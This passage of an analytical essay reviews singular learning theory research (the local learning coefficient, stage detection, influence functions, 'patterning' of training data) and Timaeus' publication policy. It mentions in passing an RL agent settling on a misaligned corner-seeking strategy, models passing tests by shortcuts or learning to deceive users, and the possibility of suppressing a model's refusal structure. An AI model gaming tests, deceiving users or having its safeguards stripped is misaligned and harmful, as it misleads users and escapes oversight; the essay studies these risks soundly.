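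Results from a second, much smaller network make a better case for the LLC's value to safety. The network had about 50,000 parameters and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones, a decline that its loss did not reveal. Over the same steps, the LLC fell markedly and many weights in the final layers shrank to zero. Statistics based on the curvature of the loss landscape did not show these stage boundaries clearly.

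The word "drives" in the paper's title implies causation, but the paper shows only that the LLC and the model's structure changed together. Its discussion leaves it to future work to establish that one causes the other. A follow-up, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), used the same type of model and the same five stages, but measured the LLC for individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. That can help researchers find where in a network a change happens.

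### A general solution that gives way to memorising

Models sometimes move from understanding to memorising during training, rather than the reverse. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They gave transformers with 2.65 million parameters a similar task of inferring a linear rule from examples, but drew the rules from a fixed list. A model could memorise the list or learn ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any rule.

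Models trained on a list of up to 128 rules ended up memorising them, while those trained on 362 or more ended up with the general method. With between 16 and 128 rules, the models first approached the general method and then moved away from it. Testing these models only at the end of training would not reveal that they had once been able to handle new rules.

Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off in the free energy formula. Memorising is slightly more accurate on the listed rules, but it becomes more complex as the list grows. The formula favours the simpler method early in training and the more accurate one later. The LLC estimates for fully trained models fit this account. The estimate for memorising rose with the length of the list, and it overtook the estimate for the general method at about the length where models began to pass through the general method during training.

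According to the theory, the general method should always give way eventually, but with long lists it never did. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, such as too little training or too small a network, but leave the question open. Their account predicts which solution should come first and that the switch should come later with longer lists, but not the step at which it should happen. They used the loss on new rules to find the turning point in each run, and a developer who wanted to keep the general solution could do the same.

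### Reinforcement learning

The newest of these experiments matters more to developers, because much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, which is how far an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The proof covers a generalised form of Bayesian learning under conditions that hold, for example, when the environment is deterministic and the network can represent a perfect strategy.

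They tested it on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 squares. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. The mouse typically went through three phases. At first it moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the corner, taking a route through the cheese if there was one. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Between phases the regret dropped sharply and the LLC jumped. Over 25 runs, the average LLC was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. (The researchers had picked the settings for these runs because they most often produced both transitions.)

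In the final phase the LLC slowly fell again while the mouse's behaviour stayed the same. The network was apparently finding a simpler way to represent the same strategy, a change researchers could not have detected from the regret or the behaviour.

A designer who stopped training in the second phase would have a mouse that seeks the corner instead of the cheese, its intended goal. Elliott and colleagues argue that a simple, misaligned strategy can persist for a long time even when a better one exists, and that this need not be a fault in the training method. But a developer can conclude from the same plateau that more training may be worth paying for.

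### Why detection falls short of prediction

In three of the four experiments, the researchers could influence the transitions or say something about them in advance, but mostly without the LLC.

| Experiment | Detecting with the LLC | Predicting | Controlling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, in ordinary training | A switch in the posterior, which ordinary training did not make | Only through the starting point |
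| Hoogland and colleagues | Yes, from the completed curve | No | No |
| Carroll and colleagues | No, they measured the LLC only after training | The order of solutions, but not the timing | Through the number of rules |
| Elliott and colleagues | Yes | The general pattern of falling regret and rising LLC | Through the reward discount and the placing of the cheese |

In the mouse experiment, a discount rate that gave more weight to distant rewards delayed the second phase, and with some settings the mouse skipped it. The researchers also tried to predict transitions from how a run was set up, rather than from LLC readings taken during it.

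Prediction is hard because the formula depends on the loss and LLC of a solution that the network has not yet found. In the earlier example, a Bayesian learner switched after about 4,170 examples to a solution with a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 5. With the same difference in LLC, the switch would come after about 1,890 examples if the new solution lowered the loss by 0.02, and after about 9,120 if it lowered the loss by only 0.005. Before the switch, researchers can measure only the network's current solution, so they have no way of knowing which of these numbers applies.

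Grokking adds another difficulty, because the LLC indicates where training is likely to end up but not how long it will take. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives formulas for the LLC in small quadratic networks. The solution that generalises has a lower LLC than the one that memorises, so the theory correctly predicts which one a Bayesian learner prefers. But the timing of the move from one to the other depends on the optimisation process.

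Other researchers have tried to make this forecast without the LLC. *Less is More* (2025) measures how many dimensions a model's internal representations of its training data fill locally. In networks learning modular addition (adding as on a clock face), this number first rose, and in the runs that grokked it then dropped markedly. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) fits a simple model to the recent course of training and raises an alarm when the fit gets worse. The method gave useful warnings on new runs, and the paper reports the trade-off between false alarms and lead time.

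Murfet's remark that the learning coefficient moves before the loss needs figures like these to support it. In the published descriptions of the toy network and the mouse experiment, the LLC rises as the loss or regret falls, so it gives little advance warning. Rival signals also work, at least on arithmetic, so developers may gain the ability Samin worried about whether or not anyone works on SLT.

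### What a reading costs

The LLC is practical to estimate even for large models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated it for Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end Nvidia chip. It used four sampling chains of 100 steps, with 32 passages of 2,048 tokens at each step, or about 26 million tokens in total.

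Each step of Pythia's original training used about 2 million tokens, so one estimate takes roughly as much computation as a dozen training steps. A hundred estimates would add about 1% to the computation for the full run of 143,000 steps. Tracking the loss adds even less, because training computes it anyway.

The sampler also has to be tuned for each model. Its step size ranged from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest, and a developer with a new model would have to find a suitable value by trial and error. The estimates also change with how much the sampler flattens the posterior, for reasons that nobody fully understands. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare estimates only between points in a single model's training, using the same sampler settings throughout.

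More seriously, the stages may not be visible in larger models. In the three smallest Pythia models the LLC rose unevenly, but in those with 160 million parameters or more it rose smoothly, with no clear pauses to mark the end of a stage. This may be because large networks learn so many things at once that the individual transitions blur together. If so, researchers would need to measure parts of a network separately, which would multiply the number of estimates.

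It could also mean that they started looking too late, since the earliest checkpoint in the study was at step 2,000. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how Catherine Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers and found that all those with more than one layer formed induction heads abruptly, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. On Pythia's schedule that would be between about steps 1,200 and 2,400, so this well-known transition could have been nearly over by the first measurement.

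Olsson's team found this stage without the LLC, using a score for in-context learning that compares a model's loss late in a passage with its loss near the beginning. A developer usually knows which abilities a model should acquire and can test for them directly. Researchers can use the LLC without knowing in advance what to look for, which matters more to a safety researcher who fears a change that no test covers.

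### Using the signal to train a better model

The simplest way for a developer to use the LLC would be to decide when to stop training. *Don't stop me now* (2026) describes the two usual procedures, both of which rely on a model's score on held-out validation data. Developers either train for a fixed time and then pick the checkpoint with the best score, or stop once the score has failed to improve for a while. No one appears to have published a test of a stopping rule based on the LLC.

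Such a rule could easily go wrong. In the mouse experiment, the LLC levelled off in the second phase as well as the third, so anyone who stopped at the first plateau would have missed the best strategy. A falling LLC is also hard to interpret. It accompanied growing fragility in the small regression network, but no change in behaviour in the mouse's final phase.

Developers could branch a training run even if the LLC only detects a stage after it has happened, because they save checkpoints regularly anyway. If a developer notices that a model acquired a useful or harmful structure around step 50,000, they could go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with different data or settings. Safety researchers could also rerun the stretch of training in which a bad trait formed. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this with the LLC.

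The case for using the LLC to set the learning rate (the size of each training step) rests on the finding by Lau and colleagues that image networks trained with higher rates ended up with a lower LLC and better test scores. They set the rates first and measured the LLC afterwards. There appears to be no published attempt to use the LLC to adjust the rate during training. Researchers do have automatic methods that don't use the LLC. For example, *AutoSGD* (Surjanovic, Bouchard-Côté and Campbell, 2025) presents a method that decides during training whether to raise or lower the rate, and reports strong results on a variety of tasks.

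The same finding suggests a way to choose other hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the batch size. If several runs all reach zero training loss, the one with the lowest LLC may generalise best. But Lau and colleagues could see which networks generalised best by testing them on new images, which takes far less computation than estimating the LLC. The LLC would therefore help most when good test data are scarce. It would help little in choosing between models of different sizes, because the estimates are hard to compare across models. No published work seems to have tested this use either.

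A more ambitious developer could add the LLC to the loss as a penalty, so that training favours simple solutions. The idea is plausible, since Elliott and colleagues cite other groups that used a preference for simplicity to improve reinforcement learning. But at Pythia's settings, estimating the LLC at every training step would make training take about thirteen times as much compute, even before working out how to change the weights to lower the LLC. There appears to be no published test of a direct penalty. *Patterning* steers the LLC through the training data instead, which takes less compute.

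A penalty could also make the model worse. In the toy network and the mouse experiment, better solutions had a higher LLC, so a strong penalty would have kept the mouse running to the corner. A penalty makes more sense when two solutions have about the same loss, as in grokking. A developer would have to know which case applied before choosing the penalty's strength.

The lack of published tests is only weak evidence that the LLC is useless for training, because companies have little reason to publish a method that gives them an advantage, and researchers seldom write up failures. But without published tests, the worry about stage detection is still based on what the tool might do, three years after Samin raised it.

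### Compressing a trained model

Compression is the exception, because researchers have compared the LLC with how compressible a model is, which affects developers' costs. A smaller model needs less memory and answers faster. Urdshals and colleagues cite the example of Meta, which used quantization to roughly halve the memory its Llama models need and double their speed. Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, as one of a limited number of values.

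The researchers quantized Pythia checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000 and looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more values. For each model, the relation was nearly linear over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 after they excluded checkpoints outside this range.

One would expect this from the theory, because rounding a network's parameters does little harm if they can vary a good deal without raising the loss. In the paper's approximate formula, each parameter needs (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the acceptable rise in loss.

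The other compression methods gave weaker results. When the researchers replaced large weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly followed the LLC, but for the largest model the relation flattened late in training. When they removed attention heads at random, the results were too irregular for a comparison.

The close fit for quantization also has a less interesting explanation, which is that the LLC rises and models become harder to compress over training. The two would therefore correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. The researchers note that plotting compressibility against the training step gives curves of much the same shape. A loss increase of 0.5 is also generous, since it lowers the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the actual next token by about 40%, though they got similar results with other thresholds.

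A developer cannot yet use the formula to find out how small a model can get, mainly because the absolute LLC values are unrealistic, as the researchers acknowledge. The estimated LLCs for Pythia are in the hundreds. With the tolerance ε set to 0.5, the formula implies that a model with 6.9 billion parameters would fit into only a few hundred bits. The formula strictly applies only to small tolerances, but even a tolerance of one in a million would bring the total to only several thousand bits.

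They openly discuss the benefits of better values. They write that halving a model's memory use could double what it earns on the same chips, and that knowing the theoretical limit on compression would matter to anyone deciding how much to invest in it. They add that defenders could use a limit on how far a capability can be compressed to work out how much data a thief would have to steal.

For now, the paper gives developers no new way to compress a model, and they can test an existing method by applying it and measuring the loss. They would learn something new from the LLC if it showed how much a better method could improve on existing ones, but that would require accurate absolute values.

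## Using the theory to choose and order training data

Developers can change what a model learns by changing its architecture and loss function, its optimiser or its training data. Hoogland claimed in a 2025 post that alignment and capabilities work now differ mainly in the data, and he expressed this in set notation, with alignment as a subset of capabilities. Developers align a model by training it on demonstrations of good behaviour, people's choices between pairs of answers, or feedback that follows a written list of principles. They can use the same techniques to make it a better programmer.

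Detecting stages has so far given developers little they can use, but they already choose their training data. The researchers' work on "writing" is therefore more directly relevant to the concern about capabilities.

### The argument for learning to write

*You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 position paper by Hoogland, Murfet and six colleagues, makes the fullest case for this work. They argue that patterns in the data determine the structures that form inside a model, and that these structures determine how it behaves in new situations. Two networks can fit the training data equally well but compute their answers differently, and therefore behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. Tests of a finished model can miss this difference because they can't cover every situation.

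Better instructions may not solve the problem. Even if developers gave a model a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and fully aligned behaviour fit them all better than anything else, training could still produce a simpler solution that fits most of the examples. If the simple solution in the earlier worked example were misaligned and the complex one aligned, a Bayesian learner would favour the misaligned solution for about the first 4,170 examples, even though the aligned one fits the data better.

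The position paper adds that the world itself contains patterns developers may not want a model to learn, such as the fact that acquiring resources helps with almost any goal. A very capable system might also learn that people make worse decisions than it does, and then sideline them while leaving them formally in charge. Current safety training offers limited protection because researchers have shown that further training can easily undo it.

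The paper therefore calls for a mathematical foundation for reading and, for writing, a science of which patterns people put into the data and what behaviour results. With that science, developers could move gradually from indirect to direct programming of models.

Direct programming would be valuable to any developer, but the paper does not discuss dual use. It answers the objections that trial and error will be enough for alignment and that a deep understanding of networks is out of reach, but not the objection that such an understanding might speed up capabilities. Hoogland came closer in his post, where he conceded that better tools for reading and writing would not guarantee safety by themselves and would add to the risk that other areas of safety have to handle. He did not say what the added risk was, though faster capabilities progress is an obvious candidate.

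### How one example affects another

To choose data well, a developer needs to know how each example affects the model. Influence functions, which statisticians have used since the 1970s, estimate how the loss on one example (the query) would change if training gave slightly more weight to another. The extra weight pushes the parameters, and the curvature of the loss landscape determines how far they move before they settle again, so the calculation divides the push by the curvature. A neural network's loss landscape has no curvature in many directions, so the division fails. Practitioners therefore add a small constant to the curvature and approximate the rest of the calculation. EK-FAC is among the best of these approximations.

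*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the division by using the same noisy sampling used to estimate the LLC. At each sampled point, the method records the loss on the training example and on the query. If the two losses rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight should lower the loss on the query. The Bayesian influence function is minus the covariance of the two losses, so a negative value means the example helps.

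In an invented case, three stops give losses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on the training example and 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 on the query. The sample covariance is 0.02, so the influence is −0.02. Raising the training example's weight by 10% should lower the expected loss on the query by about 0.002.

In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the method linked words to their translations ("She" and "elle") and numerals to their spellings ("3" and "three"). Kreer and colleagues tested its accuracy on a small image classifier by retraining the classifier on many random subsets of its data and checking how well the influence scores predicted the resulting losses. The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC and better than TRAK and GradSim, though EK-FAC was about five times faster. In a fine-tuning test on a language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC.

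On large models, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. That comparison used only 400 training passages and 18 queries, and the gap would narrow with more queries because EK-FAC does much of its computation up front. Kreer and colleagues did not test accuracy on these models because retraining them would have taken too much compute. They have not yet shown that the method is both fast and accurate on a large language model, which is what a developer would need.

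They write that the ultimate aim of such methods is to guide interventions such as data filtering and curriculum design. Developers filter data and design curricula to get better models, so this aim covers capabilities as well as safety. But their retraining experiments tested only whether the methods could predict the effect of training on a random subset, which is easier than finding a subset that beats the full data set.

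### When an example matters

Influence can also change during training. According to SLT, a learner in the middle of a phase transition divides its probability between two solutions. If the solutions differ in their loss on both examples, this adds a term to the covariance equal to p(1 − p) times the product of the two differences, where p is the probability of one solution. If both differences are 0.4, the term is 0.04 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.0016 at p = 0.99. Influence should therefore peak at transitions, especially between examples on which the two solutions' losses differ most.

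Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found such peaks in a small linear network that learned the features of eight plants and animals. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about sparrows. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the same example made learning about sparrows harder. Removing the dog example for only 100 passes through the data had the largest effect on other examples when the measured influence was greatest.

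They then tried a timed change to the training data of a language model with 3 million parameters, targeting the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. They gave tokens in such patterns four times the usual weight for 500 steps, starting at a different point in each run. All runs had the same initial parameters and data order.

| Steps with extra weight | Effect on the induction circuit |
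|---|---|
| Early windows, before step 2,000 | Formed later or failed to form stably |
| 2,000 to 2,500 | Formed much as usual |
| 4,000 to 4,500, or 5,000 to 5,500 | Formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of about 7,000 |

The influence measurements matched these results. Extra weight helped when the influence between induction tokens was quickly becoming more negative, and hurt when it was more positive. This is the closest the research has come to a curriculum, since the runs differed only in the timing of the extra weight.

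The procedure is still some way from being useful. Lee and colleagues reported how strongly the circuit had formed, but not the model's overall loss or any saving in compute. All the runs shared one initialisation, so other starting points might give different timings. The researchers measured influence in a run that gave no data extra weight, so a developer following the procedure would have to train the model once to learn when to intervene in a second run. Measuring influence and adjusting the data during a single run would avoid the extra run, but they did not try this.

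Lee and colleagues also mention that curricula have had limited success in practice, which is a general reason for doubt. One common explanation is that a network learns the easy patterns first whatever order the examples come in, so ordinary training already produces a curriculum. The changes in influence fit this explanation, since they imply that different examples become important at different times without anyone arranging it. If ordinary training already produces most of the ordering, a developer has less to gain by ordering the data.

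### From a desired structure back to the data

An influence function describes how data affects the loss on a query. A susceptibility generalises this to any measured property of a model. *Structural Inference* (2025) used susceptibilities to study the internal structure of small language models. For an attention head, the property might be how much the loss rises when the sampler changes only that head's parameters. To calculate the head's susceptibility to a token in a given context, take the covariance between this rise and the difference between the token's loss and the average loss, then reverse the sign. The result describes how the head would respond if the training data contained slightly more of that token in that context.

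Repeating this for many heads and tokens gives a table of responses, with a row for each head and a column for each token. Researchers can use the table to interpret a network, because tokens with similar columns tend to have something in common. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) grouped tokens by their columns for Pythia-14M and found 510 interpretable clusters, including grammatical patterns, computer code and mathematical notation. Half of the clusters matched features found with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into simpler parts.

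Patterning uses the same table to choose changes to the training data. If χ (chi) is the table, a small change dh in the data changes the measured properties by about dμ = χ dh. A researcher who wants a particular dμ solves this equation for dh.

Suppose adding one unit of code raises one property by 2 and a second by 1, while adding one unit of fiction raises each by 1. The response matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. To raise the first property by 0.1 and leave the second unchanged, the researcher adds 0.1 units of code and removes 0.1 units of fiction. The first property then changes by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the second by 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

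The calculation becomes less reliable when different kinds of data have similar effects, because the same goal can then require larger changes to the data, and the equation holds only for small ones. For example, if fiction raised the second property by 0.6 instead of 1, the same goal would require 0.3 more units of code and 0.5 fewer of fiction. Real problems also have far more tokens than properties, so there are many possible answers. The method picks the smallest using the pseudoinverse, a generalised form of matrix inversion.

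### Speeding up or blocking a circuit

George Wang and Murfet tried this in *Patterning*. Their first experiment used a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. They broke the response table into pairs, each linking a pattern in the data to a pattern in the model. The second-strongest pair linked repeated sequences in the text to the induction circuit. According to the equation, they could therefore strengthen or weaken the circuit by putting more or less weight on the tokens in those sequences.

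They gave the tokens with the strongest scores 0, 1, 2 or 4 times the normal weight throughout training, and trained four models with each setting. As the equation predicted, the circuit hardly formed with a weight of 0, and it formed sooner and more strongly with a weight of 2 or 4 than with the normal weight. The models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

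The extra weight did not lower the overall loss. Wang and Murfet tested one model of each kind on ordinary text from the original data, and the one with normal weights had the lowest loss. The model with the circuit blocked had the highest, as expected, because repeated sequences are common and useful to predict. The models with extra weight also did worse than the normal one, even though they had acquired a useful structure sooner. Extra weight on some tokens leaves relatively less for everything else the model has to learn.

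Blocking the circuit also changed the model's responses to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words, which the researchers had not targeted. This limits how far a developer or a safety researcher could rely on the method to change one structure without affecting others.

Measuring the responses took far more compute than training the small model. Wang and Murfet estimate that training took about 15 million forward passes (a forward pass runs the network once on an example), while scoring enough tokens for the experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many.

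Wang and Murfet expect measurement to take less compute relative to training as models grow. The compute needed for the most efficient training grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the compute needed to measure a fixed sample of text at one checkpoint grows in proportion to that number. Such a measurement took about three times as much compute as training the small model, but would take about 0.3% as much as training a model a thousand times larger. However, the circuit experiment scored a large share of the training data token by token, and larger models train on more data. If researchers had to score the same share each time, the compute for scoring would also grow with the square of model size and would stay near 500 times that of training. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the scores, or intervening only in short critical periods.

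A developer could also score data with a small model and use the resulting weights to train a large one. If the large run takes 100,000 times as much compute as the small one, measurement equivalent to 500 small runs adds only 0.5%. The approach would save compute only if the weights also suited the large model and reduced its training compute by more than that. This possibility makes the compute needed for measurement a weaker safeguard, though the experiments in *Patterning* did not test it.

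The two attempts to speed up the circuit also produced conflicting evidence about when to intervene. The circuit formed sooner when Wang and Murfet gave their chosen tokens fourfold weight from the first step, but later or not at all when Lee and colleagues did so for only 500 early steps. The teams chose tokens differently, and removing the extra weight may itself have disturbed training. These results do not yet provide developers with a reliable rule for when to give a model which data.

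Lee and colleagues chose their tokens with a simple rule that also provides a rough comparison for patterning. They marked a token whenever it and the token before it had already appeared together, in that order, earlier in the text. The rule needs no response table, and the circuit still formed sooner in the later windows. When people already know what a structure does and which text exercises it, they may be able to encourage it without SLT. Susceptibilities would be more useful for a structure that nobody has identified yet.

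### Choosing between two rules

The second experiment in *Patterning* comes closer to the researchers' aim of controlling how a model generalises. It used a task from earlier work by other researchers, in which small transformers judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. "(())" is correctly nested, but "())(" is not, even though it has as many opening as closing brackets. The training data had no incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of each bracket, so a model could score perfectly by learning the nesting rule or by just counting the brackets.

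The omitted strings show which rule a model has learned. A model that checks nesting rejects them and scores near 1, while one that counts accepts them and scores near 0. Training on the original data produces both types of model, depending on factors such as their random starting points.

Wang and Murfet measured how 1,024 training strings affected the LLC of 30 existing models. They compared the three models that scored best on the omitted strings with the three that scored worst, and looked for strings whose effects on the two groups differed most. One type was a correct string with two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". Adding these should raise the LLC of the nesting rule, making it less likely to be learned by a model biased toward simple solutions. Another type had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and should have made models less likely to learn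 counting.

They generated more strings of each type, replaced some of the ordinary incorrect strings with them, and trained 100 models on each data set.

| Training data | Average score on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More strings that are almost nested | 0.004 |
| More strings that are almost equal | 0.497 |

All 100 models trained on the almost nested strings learned to count. With the almost equal strings, more models learned to check nesting, but many still did not. The researchers changed which rule the models learned without showing them any string that the two rules label differently, which is strong evidence for patterning on this task.

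The models moved in the intended direction, but the measurements did not fit the explanation. The almost equal strings should have raised the LLC of the counting rule. They lowered the LLC of both rules, and lowered it more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their change to the data was too large for an equation that assumes small changes. Someone using the method for safety would want the explanation to be right too, since relying on a wrong one may lead to the opposite result next time.

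The method also required the researchers to know in advance which models had learned to check nesting, which they determined by testing the models on the omitted strings. A developer who had such a test could instead train several models and keep the best, or add some of the test strings to the training data. Patterning would be more useful to a safety researcher who could tell a good model from a bad one by some other means, but could not train on the situations in which they differ.

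### Better models or cheaper ones

These experiments show that people can influence which structure or rule a model acquires. None of them made the comparison needed to show that people can also train a model with less compute. For that, researchers would have to train to a fixed loss on ordinary data with and without the intervention, count the compute used for the measurements, and give an established data selection method the same compute budget.

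| Experiment | Changed what the model learned | Reached the same loss with less compute |
|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit, weights changed throughout | Yes | No, the loss was higher and measuring cost far more than training |
| Induction circuit, weights changed for 500 steps | Yes | Not tested, as the results cover only the circuit |
| Brackets | Yes | Not tested |
| Image classifier, random subsets | No, it tested predictions | Not tested |

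*Patterning* mentions existing methods of selecting data for language models and says they have a different aim, such as lowering the loss or raising a benchmark score. That is a fair reason to develop a new method, but a comparison was still needed. It could have tested whether choosing bracket strings with an established method also changed the rule that models learned. Kreer and colleagues did compare their method with rivals, but only on how well it predicted the effects of data.

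For a developer, choosing what a model learns can be as valuable as saving compute. In the bracket task, the designer wants the model to learn the nesting rule, so raising the average score on new strings from 0.310 to 0.497 is a gain in capability. Each model was trained on about the same amount of data. A company whose coding model passes its tests by a shortcut would pay for a way to make it learn the real rule. The same method might stop a model from learning to deceive its users. So evidence that patterning controls generalisation supports both the hope for safety and the worry about capabilities, even without evidence that it makes training cheaper.

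Suppressing a structure also seems easier than encouraging one. A weight of zero almost eliminated the induction circuit, and the almost nested strings eliminated the nesting rule, while the attempt to promote nesting only partly worked. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference in the bracket task to almost nested strings being rare in the original data, so adding some had a larger effect. If suppression is easier in general, safety researchers would gain somewhat more than developers, because safety researchers often want to stop a structure from forming. But someone could also suppress a structure that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

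### Reward models and the problem of what to aim for

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) later turned to a more practical application, reward models, which score a language model's answers so that reinforcement learning can strengthen the good ones. A reward model may learn to favour long answers merely because people often preferred them in its training data. The method measures how each pair of preferred and rejected answers in the Skywork dataset affects such a bias, then reweights the pairs and retrains the reward model.

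Developers and safety researchers want much the same thing from reward models. A language model trained with a biased reward model may learn to pad its answers to get higher scores, which is a small case of misalignment and also makes the model a worse product. Better reward models would help developers wherever they use reward scores in reinforcement learning.

The measurements remain in doubt for large models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) write in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that researchers have applied SLT's sampling methods to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. But in Ji, Wang and Sun's tests on the billion-parameter Pythia model, the sampler's standard settings moved each weight by several times its size, so the sampler explored models whose predictions differed from those of the model under study. When the sampler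 was pulled toward the original weights strongly enough to preserve the predictions, its results reflected little but that pull.

Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, used a different procedure, which stays in regions where the model's predictions barely change. They followed 144 components of the model through training on a bracket task. A simple measure of curvature changed along with how much the model depended on each component, with a median correlation of 0.51. Most of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, though two other measures gave some information about individual components. These results give some support to the idea that the loss landscape reflects a network's structure, and they also show that targeting one component in a large model may take a lot of work.

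Even with a perfect response table, people would still have to decide what to aim for. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that using patterning for alignment depends on someone being able to specify the desirable structures. One of their example targets is a model in which no component responds to patterns of deception in the data. To use it, a researcher would first have to collect data that capture deception in general, including forms that nobody has thought of. Resolution has made a similar point about the theory as a whole, which it says may supply the "knobs" but not their settings. A developer can try several settings and watch the loss, but a safety researcher has no comparable measure of whether a model has stopped being able to deceive.

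## What Timaeus kept confidential and what it published

In 2023, Murfet and his colleagues planned to assess privately the risk that their work would speed up AI capabilities, and they would not say publicly how they thought it might do so. In 2026, Wang and Murfet published *Patterning* at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, where any developer can read their method. Over those three years, the researchers adopted a more open publication rule and went from building tools that measure networks to building tools that change them.

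### The confidential assessment

Hoogland, Murfet, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden described the assessment in a 2023 funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. They had just published the developmental interpretability agenda and wanted six months to find out whether it was viable. Most of their goals were experiments, such as looking for phase transitions in small networks. They also planned to "conduct a confidential capability risk assessment of DevInterp" (developmental interpretability).

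Asked how the project could be harmful, they wrote that their work, like other interpretability research, could inadvertently accelerate capabilities, but added, "We're not about to share the particular ways we think this could occur". They called the risk "quite low for the next year" but were less confident about the longer term, so the proposal included a fellowship for assessing capability risks. They did not say who would read the results or what they would do if the results were bad.

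"Quite low" is hard to check because it comes with no probability or definition of the harm. It could mean a small chance of a large gain for developers or a fair chance of a trivial one. Based on public evidence, the forecast for the first year looks right. The team's results from that period concern small networks, and no developer seems to have reported using them to train a stronger model. But the team was worried about the longer term, and neither its next funding proposal nor its August 2026 final report on that proposal updates the longer-term estimate.

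The secrecy also didn't cover every way singular learning theory might speed up capabilities. Samin had already asked in public about predicting phase transitions, and Murfet named two more possible routes in a comment on scaling laws. Presumably the team wanted to protect something more specific, such as an experiment it expected to work.

The assessment was also due to run during the same six months as the research it was meant to assess. By then the team had held a summit with about 140 participants online and 40 in person, recorded more than 30 hours of lectures and promised about 200 pages of lecture notes. A bad result could have changed later plans but would have come too late to keep the basic ideas within a small group.

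A search for the outcome of the assessment found nothing. Timaeus may have completed it and kept it confidential as planned, or may have dropped it, and the lack of a published result fits either possibility. Timaeus' 2024 funding proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, calls the 2023 project successful and lists its findings on the LLC and on stages of training, but does not mention the assessment or the fellowship.

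### What Timaeus promised at its launch

In the FAQ of its October 2023 launch announcement, Timaeus said that progress in SLT or developmental interpretability could contribute to faster AI progress in the medium term. It said it was seeking advice from other alignment researchers and organisations, and that by the end of the research sprint it was then running, it would have "institutional forms to help us navigate this risk". It did not explain the phrase, which could range from a board with the power to stop a paper to a regular conversation among colleagues.

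Timaeus also recognised that scientists it drew into alignment through its outreach might end up speeding up capabilities. It answered that scientists were already starting to think about AI risk on their own, so the open questions were when they would contribute and what they would work on. This argument is reasonable for scientists in general but weaker for SLT, which very few people knew and most of those scientists would probably not have come across for some time.

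A commenter then wrote that publishing by default seemed risky, because interpretability might lead to dangerously powerful systems long before anyone understood enough to direct them. The commenter asked whether Timaeus was considering a different policy. Timaeus replied that its policy was already "not publish-by-default", that its current projects "do not pose a significant risk of capabilities externalities", and that it would keep deciding project by project. Someone else replied in favour of a strong prior towards publishing this sort of research.

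"Not publish-by-default" could mean that a team keeps every result private until someone makes a case for releasing it, or that it has no default and considers each result separately. The mention of project-by-project decisions suggests the second meaning, which is a much weaker commitment. The team would have to think about each project, but could still decide either way when it is unsure.

A few months later, the institutional forms that Timaeus had promised were due. Timaeus had described the sprint as a test of the assumptions behind its approach, and in February 2024 it reported that it had validated the basic premises. The same update covers papers, software, talks, events, staffing and fundraising, but not the institutional forms or the risk assessment. No public description of the forms has turned up. They may exist internally, and Timaeus may have had in mind the project-by-project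 risk assessments that it promised later in 2024.

The best indirect evidence is an interview Filan published in May 2024, in which Murfet said he had no very systematic way of dealing with the trade-off. Murfet was still at the University of Melbourne and was not speaking for Timaeus. But he had originated the agenda and was senior author on many of its papers, so a formal procedure for reviewing them would normally have involved him.

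### Publication becomes the default

In its 2024 proposal, Timaeus reversed the emphasis and made publication the default. It wrote that it was aiming for the major conferences and journals, "subject to case-by-case considerations of capability risk". It also committed to assessing each project's risk and working with the community to mitigate any harm.

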